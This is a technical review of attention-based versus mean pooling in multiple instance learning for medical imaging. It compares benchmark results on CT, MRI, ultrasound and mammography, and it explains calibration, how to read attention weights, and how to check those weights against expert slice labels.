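| Task | Scans | Mean | ABMIL | TransMIL | SmAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, CT (OASIS-3) | 662 | 0.701 | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.661 |
| Alzheimer's, MRI (ADNI1) | 2,294 | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.664 |
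| Alzheimer's, MRI (OASIS-3) | 1,620 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Bleeding, CT, small set | 1,149 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| Bleeding, CT, full set | 21,744 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Covert infarct, MRI, small set | 800 | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.610 |
| Covert infarct, MRI, large set | 10,000 | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| White matter disease, MRI, small set | 800 | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.681 | 0.692 |
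| White matter disease, MRI, large set | 10,000 | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.714 |

ABMIL outperformed plain averaging on only two of the nine tasks, both involving white matter disease. On the large set, its gain for white matter disease was 0.024. This is smaller than the standard deviation across the five splits, about 0.03 for each method, but all three attention models gained a similar amount on hospitals outside the training data. The gain is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, though comparing the two methods within each split would be a better test than comparing their averages.

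As the 60-image example suggests, averaging did well on bleeding because a typical bleed spans a large share of the slices. The signs of Alzheimer's disease are even more diffuse.

Covert infarcts are an exception to the rule. A small infarct appears on only a few of an MRI scan's 179 slices, so attention should have helped most here. Yet ABMIL did no better than averaging on the small set and slightly worse on the large one. A network that processed the whole volume in three dimensions reached 0.689 on the small set, so the scans held information that the slice-based models missed. Perhaps an encoder trained on photographs captures so little of such a small lesion that no weighting of its embeddings can recover it. The large set also had only 474 positive scans from which the model could learn which slices mattered, and a program had extracted the labels from radiology reports, with some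 errors. ABMIL also did poorly on the aortic stenosis examinations of Huang and colleagues, where only some views show the valve.

Harvey and colleagues tried three encoders on the OASIS-3 MRI scans, and averaging outperformed ABMIL with only one of them, the vision transformer (0.801 to 0.783). ABMIL scored higher with a convolutional encoder (0.801 to 0.788) and with an encoder built for medical images (0.791 to 0.767). They used the vision transformer for everything else partly because it worked best with simple pooling, which may have favored averaging in the other comparisons. When each method is paired with its best encoder, both score 0.801.

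Training time separates the methods more clearly than accuracy does. On the full CT set, one training run took 21 minutes with mean pooling, 42 minutes with ABMIL and 9 hours 13 minutes with TransMIL. A search over 32 settings, run one after another, would take about 11 hours with mean pooling and 12 days with TransMIL, for a gain of 0.005. ABMIL trains quickly enough that time is not a reason to reject it, but it gained nothing on this task, and its weights located the bleeding less well than a fixed curve centered on the middle slice.

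### A task with a known best answer

When averaging and attention perform equally well, either both have extracted nearly all the useful information in the embeddings or both have missed something. Nobody can tell which from results on real scans, because the best achievable AUROC is unknown. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) therefore created a synthetic task for which they could calculate it.

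Each artificial bag has 15 to 45 instances in a fixed order, and each instance is a list of 768 random numbers, the length of a typical embedding. In a negative bag, all the numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a positive bag, three neighboring instances have one particular number drawn from a distribution with mean 2. The model has to learn which of the 768 numbers matters, and the three instances can be anywhere in the bag. A single high value is weak evidence that a bag is positive, because the largest of 30 ordinary values is typically about 2 as well.

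Because the recipe is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a bag is positive. No classifier can beat this *Bayes estimator* on average. Write x_j for the number that matters in instance j, S for the number of instances, R for the length of the raised block and Δ for the size of the shift. The evidence for a positive bag is the likelihood ratio

Λ = 1/(S − R + 1) × Σ_u exp(Δ(x_u + … + x_{u+R−1}) − RΔ²/2),

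where u runs over every place the block could start. Half of the bags are positive, so the probability is Λ/(1 + Λ). In effect, the estimator slides a window of length R along the bag and looks for a place where the values are high together.

Suppose three instances in a bag of 30 have the value 2 and the others have the value 0. If the three are next to each other in the middle of the bag, Λ is about 15 and the probability is 0.94. If they are far apart, Λ is about 0.045 and the probability is 0.04. Mean pooling and ABMIL must produce the same output for both bags because they ignore order.

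With 10,000 training bags, maximum pooling, mean pooling and ABMIL each had an AUROC at least 0.04 below that of the Bayes estimator. TransMIL, which can use order, was at least 0.03 below it. SmAP came closest, with a gap of 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022). Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes nearly matched the best possible result by setting TransMIL's parameters by hand, so the architecture could represent a good solution, but training failed to find it.

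For the 2026 comparison, Harvey and colleagues changed the settings to resemble the CT data. Each bag had 20 to 60 instances, and positive bags contained a block of 12 whose values were raised by only 0.5. One raised instance is almost useless on its own, because its value exceeds an ordinary one only 64% of the time. Even with 10,000 training bags, TransMIL and SmAP barely improved on mean pooling, and all three fell at least 0.04 short of the best possible AUROC.

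So a tie with averaging does not mean that averaging has used all the available information. It is unclear how far this applies to separate images, because the two artificial tasks reward a model for noticing neighbors, and the clips of an echocardiogram have no neighbors in that sense. In a version with only one raised instance, where order is irrelevant, ABMIL matched the Bayes estimator when its parameters were set by hand. So the design of ABMIL need not be the obstacle for unordered images, but it may still fail to learn good scores from a few thousand patients.

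### Probabilities that mean what they say

AUROC measures only ranking, but a doctor deciding on surgery also needs the predicted probability to be right. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. Doubling every logit leaves the AUROC unchanged but turns a predicted risk of 80% into 94%.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts N patients into groups by predicted probability. If group m has n_m patients, an average prediction of p_m and an observed share o_m with the disease, then

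ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |o_m − p_m|.

Suppose 80 patients have an average predicted risk of 10%, and 12 of them (15%) have cancer. Another 20 have an average predicted risk of 90%, and 15 of them (75%) have cancer. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, compared pooling methods on both counts. They used 8,824 ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 1,457 patients at 11 centers in six countries. Tissue analysis had shown that 37% of the tumors were malignant. Patients had between 1 and 30 images each, averaging six. Each patient's images are separate images from one examination, so the study is more relevant here than work on slices or slide patches.

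The simplest method classifies each image separately and averages the probabilities. The others pool the embeddings and train on whole patients. The researchers tested each method both by five-fold cross-validation, in which training and test patients come from the same centers, and by leaving out one center at a time.

| Method | AUROC, same centers | ECE, same centers | AUROC, new center | ECE, new center |
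|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of per-image probabilities | 0.905 | 0.033 | 0.863 | 0.020 |
| Mean of embeddings | 0.893 | 0.069 | 0.867 | 0.100 |
| Maximum of embeddings | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Gated attention | 0.906 | 0.087 | 0.871 | 0.106 |

Gated attention and the average of per-image probabilities ranked patients about equally well. Their AUROCs differed by 0.001 and 0.008, well within the confidence intervals, which extend about 0.015 to 0.02 on either side of each AUROC. Their calibration errors differed much more. At a new center, the error was 0.020 for the per-image average and 0.106 for attention, whose predictions were too close to 0 or 1.

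Geysels and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discrimination and calibration that comes with attention. From their table, attention seems to be only part of the cause. At new centers, the mean of the embeddings had a calibration error of 0.100, nearly as large as that of attention, so most of the increase in error came with the switch from single images to whole patients. The per-image model may be better calibrated because averaging probabilities pulls a patient's prediction toward the middle when the images disagree. Another possible reason is that it had 8,824 training examples, while the others had 1,457.

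They also tried giving less weight to images whose own prediction was uncertain. This slightly raised both the cross-validation AUROC (from 0.906 to 0.908) and the calibration error (from 0.087 to 0.093).

None of these figures include a correction after training. A common correction replaces each logit s with α + ζs, with α and ζ fitted on patients not used in training. A ζ below 1 shrinks overconfident predictions, and any positive ζ preserves their ranking. Poor calibration is therefore a weaker objection to attention when a hospital has its own labeled patients for fitting the correction. Without such patients, the per-image average looks safer on this evidence.

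### Mammograms, small ultrasound examinations and ejection fraction

Mammography allows a fairly direct test of the rule about focal evidence, because two public datasets differ in how often a malignant case includes an image without cancer. The share is only 3% in the CBIS data but 97% in the VinDr data, where the reason is usually that the other breast is healthy. Pathak and colleagues trained models with several kinds of pooling on both datasets, and on about 19,600 four-image cases from a Dutch hospital group.

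| Pooling | CBIS | VinDr | Dutch hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of image probabilities | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention over image probabilities | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mean of embeddings | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Attention over embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gated attention over embeddings | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Attention by breast, then between breasts | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When the models pooled embeddings, attention had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.02 lower than averaging on CBIS and higher by about as much on VinDr. Both differences are in the direction the rule predicts, but they are within the variation between runs. Attention that first combined the views of each breast and then weighed the two breasts did better than averaging on all three datasets. This two-step structure reflects the fact that cancer often occurs in only one breast, and it may have helped as much as the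 learned weights did.

The only large gain, from 0.76 to 0.83, came when the models pooled probabilities on the Dutch data. Averaging probabilities causes a problem when the model trains on the label of the whole case. If cancer shows in two of four images, a perfect image classifier would average 0.5, and the training loss would push it to call the healthy images malignant too. Geysels and colleagues avoided this by training on single images with the patient's label. This mislabels any image without a tumor, but most images in an ovarian tumor study presumably show the tumor.

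*C²LUE* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling methods for very small bags of thyroid and breast ultrasound images, with the same encoder, the same training schedule and five random seeds.

| Pooling | Thyroid, AUROC | Breast, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of image probabilities | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| ABMIL | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Gated ABMIL | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| TransMIL | 0.908 | 0.881 |
| Four queries, with the added loss term | 0.932 | 0.936 |

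Compared with averaging, attention raised the AUROC by about 0.01 on thyroid examinations and lowered it by about as much on breast examinations, which had at most two images each. Results varied by only about 0.005 between seeds, but that variation reflects the randomness of training, not the choice of patients. With 320 patients in the breast test set, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 is roughly 0.02. Comparing the two models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty, but the differences are still small.

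The model that Zhang and colleagues designed had the best results, but they seem to depend on its exact configuration. Its AUROC on breast examinations fell from 0.936 with four queries to 0.887 with one and 0.888 with eight. Without the loss term that balances missed cancers against false alarms, it also fell to 0.887, well below ordinary ABMIL. The model may therefore need new tuning to work on another hospital's data.

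For some measurements, such as ejection fraction, every suitable view contributes. Gao and colleagues estimated ejection fraction separately from apical four-chamber and parasternal long-axis videos in 284 studies. The average errors were 7.01 and 6.77 percentage points, respectively, and averaging the two estimates reduced the error to 6.37. When they instead learned the best weight for the four-chamber view from data, it was 0.44, close to equal weighting, and the error was 6.38. This suggests there was little to gain from preferring one view in general. The weight was the same for all patients, however, so the experiment does not rule out a gain from attention that adapts to each study.

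### How to run the comparison

The baselines should include both the average of per-image predictions and the mean of the embeddings, since either can be stronger. Maximum pooling is also useful because it shows whether a single image is enough. Plain and gated ABMIL come next. Where the views are known, it is worth adding a separate model for each view and averaging their outputs, as Gao and colleagues showed. A transformer can wait until the simpler models are in place. All methods need the same tuning budget and preferably two encoders, because changing the encoder reversed the ranking of averaging and ABMIL on brain MRI.

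Splitting the data by image would put pictures of the same patient in both the training and the test set, and the model could then score well by recognizing patients. Splitting by examination can cause the same problem, because one person may have several examinations. The ADNI1 data, for example, contain 2,294 scans of only 639 people. All the examinations of one person therefore have to stay in the same set. Searching for duplicates is also worthwhile, because Harvey and colleagues found one scan in both the training and the test part of a published CT dataset that earlier studies had used.

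A second test should leave out whole hospitals, with all tuning done on the others. In the ovarian study, moving to a new center lowered the AUROC of gated attention from 0.906 to 0.871. That drop of 0.035 is larger than any difference between pooling methods in the same study, so a gain of 0.01 within one hospital is weak evidence that a method will do better elsewhere.

Researchers should compare two models on the same patients. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws test patients at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that sample, records the difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much of the gain is due to chance in training. The table of results should also include the calibration error before and after correction.

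How large a gain must be to be worthwhile depends on the setting. An increase of 0.01 in AUROC means that the model ranks one more pair of patients correctly out of every hundred pairs, which could matter in a screening program and be irrelevant in a small clinic. The number of extra cancers found at an acceptable rate of false alarms is easier to judge. For ABMIL, which takes little computing time to train, it seems reasonable to require that the interval for the gain exclude zero at hospitals outside the training data and that calibration be no worse after correction. A transformer that needs 26 times the computing time of averaging should also beat other uses of that time, such as combining several encoders. If attention does not meet these conditions, averaging is the better default. Averaging also produces no weights that a doctor might mistake for an explanation.

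## Reading a single attention weight

An image's attention weight and its image evidence together determine how much it adds to the prediction. A row of images labeled with their weights leaves out the evidence. With a linear classifier, the logit is the weighted average of the image evidence, S = Σ_k a_k e_k, where each e_k includes the classifier's constant b. The product a_k e_k is the *contribution* of image k, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

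The original models of Ilse and colleagues meet this condition because they have one linear layer after the pooling step. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) notes that slide classifiers often end in a single linear layer too.

In the example with four images, where b is 0, the contributions are:

| Image | Weight | Image evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
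| 1 | 0.610 | +0.1 | +0.061 |
| 2 | 0.225 | +3 | +0.674 |
| 3 | 0.083 | −1 | −0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | −1 | −0.083 |
| Sum | 1 | | +0.569 |

Image 2 contributes 11 times as much as image 1, although its weight is just over a third as large. A doctor who saw only the image with the highest weight would see one that gives a probability of 52% on its own. An image's weight and its evidence can differ because the parameters V and w set the weight, while c sets the evidence.

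Contributions add up on the logit scale, not in percentage points. Adding 0.674 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 66%, but adding it to a logit of 4 raises it only from 98% to 99%.

Language models show the same gap between weight and effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, a transformer trained on text. BERT gives very large weights to the markers that separate passages, but the vectors it multiplies by those weights are so short that the markers add little to the result. For these markers, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. For a diagnosis, evidence is a better measure than length, because a long embedding at right angles to c does not change the logit.

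### Evidence for and against disease

The softmax makes every weight positive, so a weight cannot show whether an image raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a different classifier gave image 2 an evidence value of −3 and left the other values unchanged, the four weights would be the same, but the probability of disease would be 0.31 instead of 0.64.

Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, give the pathology example of benign mimics, which are areas of normal tissue that look like cancer. A model may need to give them a high weight because they are strong evidence against cancer, and a heatmap would then mark them just as it marks a tumor. On slides of kidney tumors, Javed and colleagues found no relationship between a slide's logits and the median attention score of the most heavily weighted tenth of its patches. This is unsurprising if a heavily weighted patch can either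 raise or lower a logit.

One examination can contain evidence both for and against a diagnosis. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) describes a head and neck tumor that a model wrongly classified as negative for human papillomavirus. The paper's explanation method assigns signed scores, which showed evidence for infection at the tumor's border and stronger evidence against it inside. The attention map did not separate these regions or explain the negative prediction.

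Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, measured the problem on artificial bags of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether a bag contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, so the rule determined which digits supported the label and which refuted it. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a ranking puts all the wanted items first. Ranking by ABMIL's weights scored 0.868 for supporting digits, compared with 0.306 for a random ranking. When they also ranked digits from lowest to highest weight to find refuting ones, the average of the two scores was only 0.531. That average implies a score of about 0.19 for refuting digits, below the 0.32 of a random ranking, so the refuting digits tended to have high weights.

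The model did contain the direction, however. Chraki and colleagues passed each digit through ABMIL on its own to get its image evidence, and the average score was 0.877. These bags were artificial and followed a known rule, and clinical images rarely have such clear evidence labels. But the weights lack a sign because of the softmax, regardless of the kind of image.

*Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) used a separate patch classifier to show which prediction each high-attention patch of a prostate slide supported. The study kept the quarter of patches with the most attention and colored each by that classifier's prediction, which separated tissue that looked benign from tissue that looked malignant. In one patient whose cancer returned after surgery, the patches that predicted recurrence lay mostly beside the tumor and had fewer cell nuclei than those that predicted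 cancer. The attention weights alone did not reveal that difference. The colors do not show each patch's exact contribution to the slide's prediction, because a different classifier made that prediction.

Even signed evidence has to be compared with a reference point. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, but if only 10% of patients have the disease, a well-calibrated model with no information about the patient would give a logit of about −2.2. An image with evidence of −1, or 27%, therefore raises the probability of disease despite the minus sign. Showing where the value falls among those for images of healthy patients makes it easier to interpret.

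With more than two possible diagnoses, each image still has one weight but a separate contribution to each class. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) distinguishes *which* instances matter from *what* class each supports or refutes, and a weight shows only which instances matter. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) obtains class-specific values by multiplying the weights by predictions for single time points. Suppose an image with weight 0.4 has evidence of 3 for severe valve disease, 2.8 for moderate disease and −1 for none. Its contributions are 1.2, 1.12 and −0.4. The image strongly favors disease over no disease but hardly helps to distinguish severe from moderate disease. Only the differences between contributions matter, since adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities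 unchanged.

### Comparing weights with 1/K

A weight a_k is easiest to read as K × a_k, its multiple of the weight 1/K that each of the K images would have under mean pooling. A weight of 0.05 is a fifth of the average in an examination of four images, 3.4 times the average in an echocardiogram of 68 images, and about 15 times the average in a fetal scan of 298 frames.

The differences are even larger in CT. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) used abdominal scans with between 41 and 1,727 slices. A weight of 0.01 is below average in the shortest scan but 17 times the average in the longest. Sorting slices from many patients by raw weight would therefore put slices from short scans near the top, largely because of scan length.

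Dividing by 1/K does not make the weights fully comparable. The multiple cannot exceed K, so in a breast examination with two images, no image can have more than twice the average weight. A high multiple can also be a small share of the summary. Among 1,000 patches, one with ten times the average weight makes up 1% of the summary, so even evidence of +6 adds only 0.06 to the logit. *Attention2Minority* (2023) describes this danger for small tumors on large slides.

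In ABMIL, the raw score s_k is better than the attention weight for comparisons between patients, because it does not depend on the other images. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) combines attention and evidence into one signed score that does not depend on the number of patches. Such comparisons hold only within one trained model, since another model may use a different scale.

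Displays often hide how a weight compares with 1/K. For their heatmaps, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights of each bag so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 would appear as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, making a nearly plain average look like a very uneven one.

### Near-identical frames

If the operator saves image 2 twice, each copy gets less weight than the original did, but the finding they show has more influence on the prediction. The exponentials now sum to 14.826 instead of 12.107, so the weight of each copy falls from 0.225 to 0.183. The two copies have a combined weight of 0.367, which raises the logit from 0.569 to 1.015 and the probability of disease from 0.64 to 0.73.

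The general rule is simple. Adding a copy of an image with weight a and evidence e changes the logit from S to

S + a/(1 + a) × (e − S).

Duplicating an image moves the logit toward that image's evidence. Image 1 has a positive contribution, but its evidence of 0.1 is below the current logit, so adding a copy would lower the probability from 0.64 to 0.60. A positive contribution therefore does not guarantee that adding similar images would raise the probability, or that removing the image would lower it.

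If the examination had ten copies of image 2, each copy would have a weight of 0.074, slightly below the average of 0.077 for 13 images. Together the copies would hold 74% of the weight, and the probability would be 0.90. A screen that highlighted only images with weights above the average, 1/K, would highlight image 1 and none of the ten copies.

Examinations contain many nearly identical images. Frames a few hundredths of a second apart in an ultrasound clip look almost the same, and operators often record a view more than once. *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) notes that in CT, the neighbors of a slice that shows a bleed probably show it too. It therefore makes sense to add up the weights, and the contributions, of nearly identical images before comparing them with other images. For video, the clip is a natural group.

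A second recording that shows the same defect can justify a higher predicted risk, since an artifact might not have appeared twice, but an exact duplicate adds no information. ABMIL treats both alike, so an operator who habitually saves a suspicious view several times can affect the prediction. Mean pooling has the same weakness, but taking the maximum of the image predictions does not.

### Where the contributions stop adding up

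The prediction is an exact sum of contributions from each image only if the classifier is linear. The echocardiography model of Freitas and colleagues passes its summary to small nonlinear networks, so its clip weights do not divide the prediction into contributions from each clip.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for each of two findings, and the disease requires both findings. A small network can compute the logit 8 × min(z_1, z_2) − 2. Image A has the embedding (1, 0), image B has (0, 1), and each has a weight of 0.5. Either image alone gives a logit of −2, or a 12% probability of disease. Their average embedding is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a logit of +2, or 88%. The weighted sum of the two single-image logits is −2, which has the wrong sign, and the weights don't determine how to divide the difference of 4 between the images.

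Javed and colleagues make the same point about two tumor patches that are convincing only together. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that nonlinear layers can let patches with low attention contribute substantially. Additive models classify each weighted embedding before adding the results, so the total score is again an exact sum of patch contributions.

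In a transformer, attention weights can mislead even before the classifier, because earlier layers mix information between frames. Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at frame 5's position is 30% from frame 5 and 70% from frame 9, while frame 9's own vector is unchanged. If the class token in the last layer gives a weight of 0.8 to position 5 and 0.2 to position 9, frame 9 supplies 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 of the summary, even though the display would show a weight of 0.8 for frame 5.

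Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed a similar calculation for language models, called *attention rollout*, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It multiplies the attention tables of successive layers, after accounting for the connections that carry each vector forward unchanged. Rollout agreed more closely than raw attention with importance scores computed by removing words and with scores computed from gradients. But it produces only positive numbers, so it still can't distinguish supporting from refuting evidence. In Chraki and colleagues' digit experiment, rollout on TransMIL scored 0.816 for supporting digits and 0.519 when refuting digits also counted, similar to the scores for ABMIL's weights.

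How much the mixing matters depends on the model. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attention as harder to trace back to the inputs in deeper layers, so a two-layer aggregator should be less affected than a large language model. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that words mix heavily inside a language model but remain largely identifiable from the vectors at their positions. By analogy, high attention to frame 5's position probably still gives some information about frame 5, though the analogy may be weak for ultrasound because neighboring frames resemble each other far more than neighboring words do.

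A model can also mix images and still produce a single list of weights that looks like ABMIL's. Smooth attention pooling, for example, mixes neighboring slices. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe models that process the patches with a Mamba layer, an alternative to self-attention, before ordinary attention pooling. With a linear classifier, the contributions in such models still add up exactly, but each one comes from a mixed vector rather than a single image.

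### Examinations without disease

Ilse and colleagues state that when a bag is positive, attention should give high weights to the instances that are probably positive, but they do not state what it should do when the bag is negative. Under the standard assumption, a bag is negative only if every instance is negative, so no image is more responsible for the label than another, yet the weights must still sum to 1.

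Several patterns of attention weights are compatible with a correct prediction. A model that scores images of lesions highly and all other images equally would spread its weight evenly over a healthy examination. A model that scores clear views of the aortic valve highly would concentrate its weight on those views in both healthy and diseased patients. This would also be reasonable, since a cardiologist needs a good view of the valve to rule out stenosis.

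The model can even give a large weight to an image that contains no information. If b is −2 and an image's embedding gives c·h = 0, its evidence is −2, which is already the right answer for a healthy patient. BERT's large weights on separating markers may serve a similar purpose. One hypothesis is that BERT uses these markers when there is nothing useful to collect, and Kobayashi and colleagues think the short vectors they found support it.

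Researchers rarely check the weights of negative examinations. In their CT study, Harvey and colleagues measured localization only on positive scans, because a negative scan has no diseased slices to find. Yet their training method pulls the weights toward a bell-shaped curve in negative scans too. Most patients in a screening program are healthy, so most of the weights displayed would come from examinations for which nobody has defined what the correct weights are.

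Among negative examinations, the weights seem most useful for false alarms. *Deep Instance-Level Hard Negative Mining Model for Histopathology Images* (2019) uses attention to find the patches behind false positives, so that the model can train on them again. The image evidence should confirm the choice, because a heavily weighted patch might have been evidence against disease that other patches outweighed.

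### What a displayed weight can support

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 70% from an echocardiogram of 68 images and gives one image a weight of 0.12. If the model is ABMIL, a doctor can infer that this image's embedding makes up 12% of the summary, about eight times the average share. The doctor can also infer that an image with a weight of 0.06 had a score 0.69 lower, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the two images' scores.

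The weight does not show whether the image raised the predicted risk. If the classifier is linear and image evidence ranges from −5 to +5, the image could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6 to the total logit of 0.85. The weight also does not establish that the image shows disease. If the doctor finds an abnormality in the image, this supports what *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls *causability*, meaning that the explanation makes sense to an expert. The paper distinguishes this from *causal validity*, which corresponds to faithfulness.

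An image with a low weight may still be abnormal. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) argues that attention needs to find only the most easily recognized positive patches to classify a slide correctly. Subtler abnormal images can keep low scores partly because the training gradient is proportional to the error in the patient's prediction. Once a few obvious images have made that prediction correct, the gradient is too small to raise the other scores much.

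For a model with a linear classifier, a more informative display needs almost no extra computation. Computing the evidence takes one dot product per image, and the screen could then show each image's contribution, its weight as a multiple of 1/K, and the totals for each clip.

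## Checking the weights against images that experts have labeled

Researchers often use attention weights to find the diseased images in an examination. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* states the assumption behind this practice, which is that an image's attention weight can substitute for its unknown label. This assumption is easy to test when experts have labeled the individual images.

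### How to run the check

Experts mark each image in a set of test examinations as showing the disease or not, ideally without seeing the weights. The model trains on patient labels alone. The tester checks how well the weights predict the experts' marks. This check usually covers only patients who have the disease.

Within one examination, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen image showing disease has a higher weight than a randomly chosen image without disease. Because raw weights depend on the number of images in an examination, the tester calculates the AUROC separately for each examination and then averages over patients.

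Suppose a CT scan has six slices and a bleed shows on slices 3 and 4.

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 (bleed) | 4 (bleed) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

There are eight ways to pair a slice that shows the bleed with one that does not. Slice 3 has the higher weight in all four of its pairs. Slice 4 has the higher weight in every pair except the one with slice 2, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

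A second measure, *attention correctness*, adds up the weights of the diseased images, here 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for models that caption photographs, to measure how well the attention agrees with the regions people had matched to the caption. Until then, researchers had judged such attention maps by looking at several examples.

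The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the six weights were 0.16, 0.175, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.155, their order would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.875, but attention correctness would fall to 0.35. Uniform weights would give 0.33, the share of slices that show the bleed. AUROC therefore suits a display that ranks the images, while attention correctness suits one that shows each weight's size.

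Uniform weights are a weak comparison. Their AUROC is always 0.5, and a model can beat that by favoring the same region of the body in every patient, because diseases tend to occur in certain places. A stricter comparison is a fixed rule that ignores what the images show. For CT, the rule can weight each slice by its position. Separate ultrasound images have no slice position, but a similar rule could give each image the average weight that its view received among the training patients. If attention does no better than such a rule, the test gives no evidence that the weights respond to disease in the individual patient.

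### Head CT

Harvey and colleagues ran this check on their largest CT dataset, which has 21,744 head scans and a label for every slice. Sixty neuroradiologists had annotated the data for bleeding inside the skull. Each of the three test sets contained roughly 1,480 scans with a bleed.

Their fixed rule is a bell curve centered on the middle of the scan. In a scan of S slices, slice j gets a weight proportional to

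exp(−(j − S/2)² / 2).

The table compares the curve with the weights of the trained models. Its last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when all the bleeding slices come first in the ranking.

| Weights | AUROC | Attention correctness | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (mean pooling) | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| ABMIL | 0.736 | 0.547 | 0.634 |
| TransMIL | 0.792 | 0.435 | 0.659 |
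| Smooth attention (SmAP) | 0.831 | 0.509 | 0.713 |
| Centered bell curve | 0.850 | 0.701 | 0.710 |

The bell curve had the highest AUROC without using any pixels. Smooth attention came close and tied with it on AUPRC, but ABMIL was far behind, with 0.736. Yet ABMIL did well at the task it was trained for, telling scans with a bleed from scans without one, where it reached an AUROC of 0.919.

TransMIL ranked the slices better than ABMIL but put less of its weight on those with bleeding, 44% compared with 55%. Its weights must be flatter, perhaps because they are averaged over eight attention heads. The bell curve, by contrast, is narrow, with up to 88% of its weight on the middle three slices. Its attention correctness of 0.701 therefore mostly reflects how often the central slices of a positive scan show bleeding, which is about 70% of the time. A wider curve would have a lower attention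 correctness but the same AUROC, so AUROC is the fairer comparison here.

The curve scores well because bleeds are large and usually lie near the middle. In 93% of positive scans, the bleeding slices form a single block (allowing for small gaps), and a block covers 35% of the scan on average. Suppose a scan has 30 slices and a bleed covers slices 13 to 24, so its center is three slices from the middle. Ranking the slices by distance from the middle still gives an AUROC of 0.92.

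Another experiment by Harvey and colleagues suggests why finding the bleeds would have helped ABMIL so little. They trained a classifier on the average embedding of only the slices that experts had marked as bleeding. For scans without a bleed, they used the slice positions from a randomly chosen positive scan. Even with expert labels on the test scans, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.920 for averaging all slices. Perfect weights would therefore raise the AUROC by less than 0.01. The training loss depends only on the classification, so it would hardly be lower for weights that find the bleed than for weights that do not.

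### Chest and abdominal CT

Harvey and colleagues repeated the test on two other public datasets. The chest data contain 7,279 scans with about 1.8 million slices, labeled for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The abdominal data contain 4,711 scans with 1.5 million slices, labeled for injuries to organs such as the liver, spleen and kidneys. The numbers are AUROCs averaged over three random splits, with the standard deviation.

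| Weights | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (mean pooling) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ABMIL | 0.558 ± 0.086 | 0.526 ± 0.041 |
| TransMIL | 0.585 ± 0.077 | 0.579 ± 0.003 |
| Smooth attention (SmAP) | 0.688 ± 0.043 | 0.564 ± 0.012 |
| Centered bell curve | 0.780 ± 0.002 | 0.573 ± 0.031 |
| Classifier trained on slice labels | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.717 ± 0.011 |

On chest scans, the bell curve beat the best of these models by 0.092. On abdominal scans, TransMIL scored slightly higher than the curve, although Harvey and colleagues write that the curve outperforms existing models there too. The differences are small for a dataset with only 365 positive scans, or about 61 in each test set, so no method was clearly best. Abdominal injuries can occur in organs at different heights, which probably makes the middle slice a poorer guess.

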